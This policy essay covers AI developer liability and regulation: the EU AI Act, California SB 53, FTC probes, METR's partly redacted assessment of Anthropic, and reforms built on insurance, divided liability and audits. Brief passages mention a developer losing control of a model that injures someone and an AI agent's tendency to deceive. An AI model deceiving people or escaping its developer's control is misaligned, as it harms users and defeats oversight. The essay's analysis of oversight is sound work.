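The EU AI Act covers any general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the developer sells it through an API or uses it in its own chatbot. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them for dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

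But the EU law generally applies once a developer puts a model on the market. It probably does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, unless that use is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights. Kierans and colleagues note that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods without regulators seeing them.

A developer that closed its API but kept selling a chatbot would still be subject to these laws. Closing the API could have a small effect in Europe, where the Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, based partly on whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer that dropped most of its outside builders could fall below that number.

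A regulator would probably learn nothing about the clinic patient under the American laws. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers some smaller incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone, but not an ordinary wrong answer about ibuprofen. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a single person's health, so the patient's injury might count there.

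In the US, regulators learn mainly about possible disasters, while courts learn about individual injuries. If strict liability reduced how much information comes out in lawsuits, these reporting laws would not replace the lost information about most ordinary harm.

### Who would raise the alarm?

An accident may be easier to investigate if one company holds all the records, because one court order can cover them and they can't be lost when an outside builder goes bankrupt.

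A single set of logs is also harder to check, because there is no builder's copy of a conversation to show whether the developer's copy is complete. A builder might notice that the model gives worse advice after an update, and complain publicly or tell a regulator. A developer that moves in-house has no such independent observer, and its employees have less reason than a dissatisfied customer to publicise a fault.

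California's law partly makes up for this by protecting employees who report certain dangers. It bars developers from punishing safety staff who tell the authorities about activities they have good reason to believe create a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company. The protection is narrower for everyday faults, and some employees might not want to rely on it after OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October 2026.

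Regulators can investigate without waiting for a victim or an employee to come forward. In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither company could have avoided these demands by closing its API.

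The FTC needs a legal reason to ask for information. Its investigation concerns unfair or deceptive conduct that harms consumers, which is easier to connect to a public chatbot than to a model that nobody outside the company has used. Politics may also affect who gets investigated. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

### What could METR publish about Anthropic?

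Developers can also invite outsiders to examine their internal records, as Anthropic did when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence concerned internal models, so METR could not have got it through an API or a public chatbot.

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic supplied internal test scores and data on computing power, and could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

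METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Part of the evidence was an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

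METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it listed the important evidence that it could not discuss. Some of the removals were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

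Anthropic's stated reason was competition, not liability, so a developer might remove the same evidence under any liability rule, or under none. But strict liability could give developers another reason to remove it, especially if the evidence linked a model to an injury.

The assessment did let outsiders learn about a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said in a public risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, but that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

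The difference is small, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A regulator that received only a short summary from the company, as California's does, could miss a disagreement like this.

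METR's other work suggests that a reviewer can criticise the company that invited it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a lighter review for METR that used only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review but removed nothing.

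The company removed far more from the assessment for which METR had deeper access. That might be a coincidence, since the two assessments covered different subjects, but a developer has more to hide from its competitors when a reviewer has seen more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a partial exception. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of the AI agents the companies used internally. Apart from cases noted in the report, none of the four removed anything important to its conclusions.

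Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends giving METR access similar to an employee's and letting it publish reasoned conclusions. The company says it can't publish everything because some details would help criminals or competitors. The public then depends on METR's judgement. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop good safety standards that way. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

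On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report so that the committee could see the missing evidence. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

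Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason applies less strongly to this request, because competitors would not see a confidential copy unless it leaked. In the US, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz (2026) supports the proposal in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lawmakers could use a subpoena to demand the evidence even though METR had agreed not to publish it.

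## Which rules could keep developers careful and access open?

Some reforms would make outside builders cheaper to serve, so a liable developer would have less reason to drop them. Others would give outsiders another way to examine a developer's models, even if it closed its API. Almost all of these reforms shift some cost onto victims, builders or the public.

### Exempting the supplier

The 1998 law on implant materials protects companies that only supply a raw material from liability. Under a similar law for AI, a developer would owe nothing for the clinic chatbot's answers, so liability would no longer raise the cost of serving the six-person firm. But the patient would collect only $10,000 from the firm for a $100,000 loss.

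This idea comes from implant law, and the main AI proposals don't adopt it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill does nearly the opposite, since it treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else substantially altered the model.

The exemption suits Teflon because nothing was wrong with the Teflon. Vitek chose to put it in a jaw joint, and DuPont could not have made that design safe by selling a purer plastic. But in the clinic case, the dangerous answer came from the model. Its developer chose the training data, trained the model to respond as it does, and may be the only company that can correct the error for every builder at once. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that a developer has a stronger duty to guard against fraud by its AI agent than an employer has with a dishonest employee, because the developer made the agent and its tendency to deceive, while the employer only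 hired the person.

The 1998 law still holds a supplier liable if its material fails to meet the agreed specifications. Nobody can specify every answer a model should give the way a chemist can specify a plastic, but a developer and a builder could agree on an error rate, such as one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions about drug interactions. A developer that met this standard would owe nothing to a patient who received a dangerous answer. Someone would also have to measure the rate, which would give outside testers paid work.

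A narrower exemption might cover only faults the builder introduced, such as an outdated leaflet database. That would be fairer to the patient, but a court would have to work out which company caused what, as it does when it divides a loss between them.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose a chatbot causes $10 million of harm. The developer is 20% at fault, and the builder is 80% at fault but has only $1 million. The table shows who pays under several rules.

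| Rule | Developer pays | Builder and its insurer pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $9 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Each company owes only its share | $2 million | $1 million | $7 million |
| Each owes its share, and the builder has $5 million of insurance | $2 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Each owes its share, and the builder has $7 million of insurance | $2 million | $8 million | Nothing |
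| The developer owes up to three times its share | $6 million | $1 million | $3 million |

Dividing the loss saves the developer $7 million, so it has much less reason to avoid builders with little money. But without insurance, the victims lose that $7 million.

The developer also has less reason to be careful under the divided rule. If it could spend $50,000 to cut the chance of this accident by one percentage point, it would prevent an average of $100,000 of harm. That would save the developer $90,000 under the joint rule, so it would spend the money, but only $20,000 under the divided rule, so it probably would not. The builder can lose no more than $1 million under either rule, so dividing the loss does not make the builder more careful.

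The American evidence favours divided liability more than this example suggests. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, used death certificates from 1981 to 2004 to study states that had limited the joint rule. Accidental deaths fell after the reforms, mostly among young children and the elderly, and the effect grew over time. The study excluded car accidents, which many other laws affect, and illegal drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. An earlier study had found no significant effect, and Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference partly to treating overdoses separately.

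Their theory is less encouraging for the clinic case. It predicts that companies will take too little care under a rule that divides liability when one company's precautions can substitute for the other's. An accurate model and a thorough test by the builder are partly substitutes, since either might have stopped the chatbot from recommending ibuprofen. The death records also cover accidents of all kinds, most of which probably didn't involve a large supplier with customers who couldn't pay. The records show that limiting joint liability need not make people less safe, but we can't tell from them what would happen with AI.

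Lawmakers could base the rule on who had control. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* reports that economists generally favour joint liability when one company can supervise the others, as a main contractor supervises subcontractors. They may prefer divided liability when the companies act independently. A developer that has published its weights can't supervise anyone who runs them, so there is a good reason to make it pay only its share. The API is a harder case because the developer can read the logs and suspend the clinic builder but can't see the patient. Courts would need to consider what control the developer could reasonably have used, so that it wouldn't benefit from ignoring its customers.

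*Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* compares reforms in several legal systems and finds no good general ethical argument for dividing the loss. The clinic patient might agree, since the patient had no say in which builder the developer supplied. *Joint and Several Liability*, by ATRA, a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, describes a compromise in a 1995 Oregon law, which ended the joint rule except where a defendant was found insolvent within a year of the judgment. That exception protects victims, but it makes developers wary again of builders who can't pay. A cap like the one in the last row of the table would leave each side with part of the risk.

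Victims' health insurance may pay some of the shortfall. The law professor Mark Geistfeld uses this point against strict liability in an abstract that LexBlog reproduces. If companies must insure against injuries that patients' own policies already cover, people pay for the same protection twice, the second time through higher prices. Geistfeld argues that strict liability could therefore leave people worse off even if it prevented some accidents. The objection is weaker for patients without health insurance.

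### Making builders buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would let lawmakers divide the loss without leaving victims undercompensated. It would also remove much of the developer's reason to prefer rich customers.

The builder would have to be able to afford the policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical premiums for insurance against errors in technology services at 0.3% to 3% of the maximum payout. At those rates, $7 million of cover would cost between $21,000 and $210,000 a year. A builder with $1 million could pay the lower amount, but the higher one would use up its money in about five years if it made no profit. The clinic firm, with $10,000 in savings, could not pay either amount from them.

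It might also struggle to find an insurer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. Specialist insurers do sell AI cover, with limits of up to $25–50 million per customer, which would be enough for the $10 million accident, but the market is small. If lawmakers required insurance that small builders couldn't buy, those builders would have to close even though the developer was willing to supply them.

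Trout, who works at a start-up that insures AI, thinks a broad insurance requirement for developers and the companies that deploy their models would do little for safety. Insurers would compete on price and learn how large the risks were only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

Trout would instead require the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and would ban them from using captives, which are insurers that the developers own themselves. Insurers probably wouldn't offer that much on their own. CSIS says OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million. Trout therefore suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its customers, or that the government force insurers to share the risk.

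This plan wouldn't help the clinic patient, whose injury is far too small to count as a catastrophe. An insurance requirement for builders is meant to compensate victims of ordinary accidents. Lawmakers could adopt both, but they would have to phase in the builders' requirement as insurance became available.

### Could insurers examine the models?

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases each plant's premium partly on the results. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that AI is in one way easier to assess than nuclear power was, because an insurer can red-team a working model fairly cheaply. Trout also notes that workplace injuries fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after American states had made employers responsible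 for them and insurers had sent in safety engineers. Machinery also improved over that period, so insurers don't account for the whole decline.

Insurers could keep examining models even if developers closed their APIs, so closing them would do less harm to outside scrutiny. An insurer could demand test results that no academic could get and refuse to cover a developer that withheld them.

Insurance has a poor record in cybersecurity, however. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers had little data on computer break-ins because companies mostly didn't have to report them. Insurers were unprepared for a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

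Many cyber insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that often missed important details, such as whether a company had set up its encryption properly. Stricter inspections might have driven customers to competitors. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Insurers also struggled to learn which safeguards worked, partly because lawyers sometimes kept details of break-ins out of the record.

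Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI, where experts agree even less about which safeguards work. They think insurers may help developers avoid paying for harm without reducing it, for example by requiring symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require certain protections, such as a second login step for employees. Even crude premiums can help, because a company that deploys its product more widely pays more. *Operational Agency* (2026) also expects AI insurers to develop similarly and tie premiums to particular safety practices. But CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and AI models are changing much faster than that.

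Strict liability might make insurers better examiners of developers. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by showing that its customer met the industry's usual standard. Trout notes that if one insurer covered the whole industry, it might prefer a low standard, because a higher one would expose more of its customers to claims. Under strict liability, the insurer pays whether or not its customer met the standard, so it can usually save money only by preventing accidents. It could also hide evidence of what caused an accident, though, so lawmakers would need to require incident reports as well. Trout supports such reporting duties, as do Schwarcz and Wolff.

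An insurer would still look mainly for faults likely to lead to claims and would have little interest in, say, political bias in a chatbot. It would also normally keep its findings private.

### Treating internal models the same

If strict liability applied only to models that a developer sells, the developer could avoid it by keeping a model internal. Lawmakers could prevent this by making the developer liable for harm from any use, including its own. This would remove one legal incentive to close access.

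The problem arises mainly if lawmakers build a strict rule on product law, as the model bill does. The law could state that liability does not require a sale, as under Weil's proposal. That would avoid the kind of uncertainty that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines in the EU's rules.

Even if the same liability rules applied to internal and released models, a developer might expect to pay less if it kept a model in-house, unless it also had to report accidents and keep logs. An internal model has no outside builders whose mistakes the developer might have to pay for, and victims may never learn that it harmed them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can't reliably find out which models a company uses internally or what those models can do.

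Covering internal use has a drawback too. Developers test dangerous abilities internally before release, and a strict rule would make them pay if a test injured someone, however carefully they ran it. That is fair to the victim, but it might discourage some useful tests. It would also give developers a good reason to disconnect those tests from the internet.

### Rewarding developers that let outsiders test

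Under the model bill, good testing strengthens a developer's defence and missing records weaken it. This would give developers a reason to keep some outside scrutiny even if they closed their APIs.

The reward for outside testing is uncertain. The bill refers to testers with "sufficient independence", and a developer might claim that a separate team of its own employees qualifies. Courts would also consider whether the developer had suitable access controls, such as checks on who uses the API and limits on how many requests they send. The clinic patient's lawyer could cite an easily available API as evidence of weak controls. The bill could therefore encourage a developer to invite a few testers while making it harder for everyone else to sign up. Lawmakers could fix both problems by specifying that the testers must not be employees and that giving researchers access does not count against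 the developer.

A rule that lets good testing defeat a claim rewards the developer but leaves the victim uncompensated. Ramakrishnan's proposals avoid this by increasing what a careless developer owes. A developer that lost a case to a victim would owe extra damages, either to the victim or to the government, if it had not hired credible independent investigators to look regularly for that kind of risk. It could also owe extra if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm.

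A law could make directors and senior managers personally liable after some catastrophes if they had not arranged independent investigations. It could also penalize them or the company for omitting a safety measure that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe. Personal liability could influence managers even when the possible damage was large enough to bankrupt the company, though few managers could pay for much of the damage.

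The extra damages would have to be large. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million accident, and victims could prove their case 40% of the time without an independent review. Evidence from a review would raise that to 60%.

| Extra damages if there was no review | Expected cost without a review | Expected cost with a review, before paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $300,000 |
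| $5 million | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $10 million | $400,000 | $300,000 |

If the review prevented no accidents, extra damages of $5 million would only cancel the legal risk it created, and the developer would still have to pay the investigators. With extra damages of $10 million, the developer would commission any review that cost less than $100,000. A review that prevented accidents would be worth more, but the developer can't know beforehand whether it will prevent any.

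Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change to liability can fully offset a developer's reasons to avoid finding risks. A developer waiting for a ruinous judgment might even take bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive.

Most importantly for outside scrutiny, these rewards go to developers that hire investigators, so they give a developer no reason to tolerate investigation by academics it didn't choose.

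### Protecting testers and guaranteeing access

Lawmakers could turn the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed for good-faith testers into a legal right, which would protect academics whose findings embarrassed a company. This wouldn't harm victims unless criminals posed as testers, so the law would need conditions, such as requiring testers to report dangerous faults to the developer before publishing them.

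Because testers also need accounts, a law could require access for qualified researchers, as Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does for the data of large online platforms. An AI developer might have to provide a fixed version of each widely used model, with the same settings for everyone, even if it sold no API. Researchers would need access quickly, because studying a model after people have stopped using it can't prevent many injuries.

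This would directly weaken the third link, because closing the commercial API would no longer shut out academics. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, a supporter of liability concedes that lawsuits are poor at supplying public goods such as safety research, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. A developer that pays for every injury still earns nothing from letting a university publish research that also helps its competitors.

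Developers would want protection from liability if a researcher's test went wrong. American law already protects drug companies when a generic manufacturer mishandles samples they had to sell. A similar rule for AI would remove one of developers' better reasons for refusing researchers, but anyone injured in a test could sue only the researcher. The law could require universities to carry insurance, or the government could pay for accidents in approved tests. Testing more powerful models would require stricter vetting of researchers, which would exclude some of the independent ones the law was supposed to help.

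### Checking models without waiting for a lawsuit

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can't be the main way to govern the most advanced models. The law should require developers to investigate these models' risks, and give government officials or independent private experts the power to check that they have done it well. Such checks could cover internal models and take place before anyone is injured.

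CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems against agreed standards. The main aim is to make AI easier to insure, but these organisations could also replace some of the outside scrutiny lost if a developer closed its API. CSIS also wants a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the confidential system through which pilots report safety problems. The database would give insurers some of the kind of data they lacked in cybersecurity.

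Much of the expertise auditors would need is inside the companies they would examine, and developers who chose and paid their auditors could favour lenient ones, as critics said borrowers did with credit-rating agencies. A regulator could assign the auditors instead and charge developers a fee. It could also require each auditor to publish its main conclusions, including any disagreement with the company, and keep only dangerous technical details secret. The public would have to trust the auditor about those details, as it now has to trust METR.

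Some duties might fall on builders as well. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies that modify models could be required to retest them for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents. They would limit these duties to modifications that could raise the risk to an unacceptable level, because small companies would struggle to comply with broad rules. The clinic firm, which wrote instructions and connected a database, would probably be exempt. Voluntary guidance on testing medical chatbots might help it more, and would cost it far less than an audit.

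What triggers a duty also matters. If a developer had to pay for an audit only when it opened an API, it could avoid the cost by not opening one. If the duty depended on what the model could do, the developer would pay for the same audit whether it sold access to the six-person firm, launched its own medicines chatbot or kept the model to itself.
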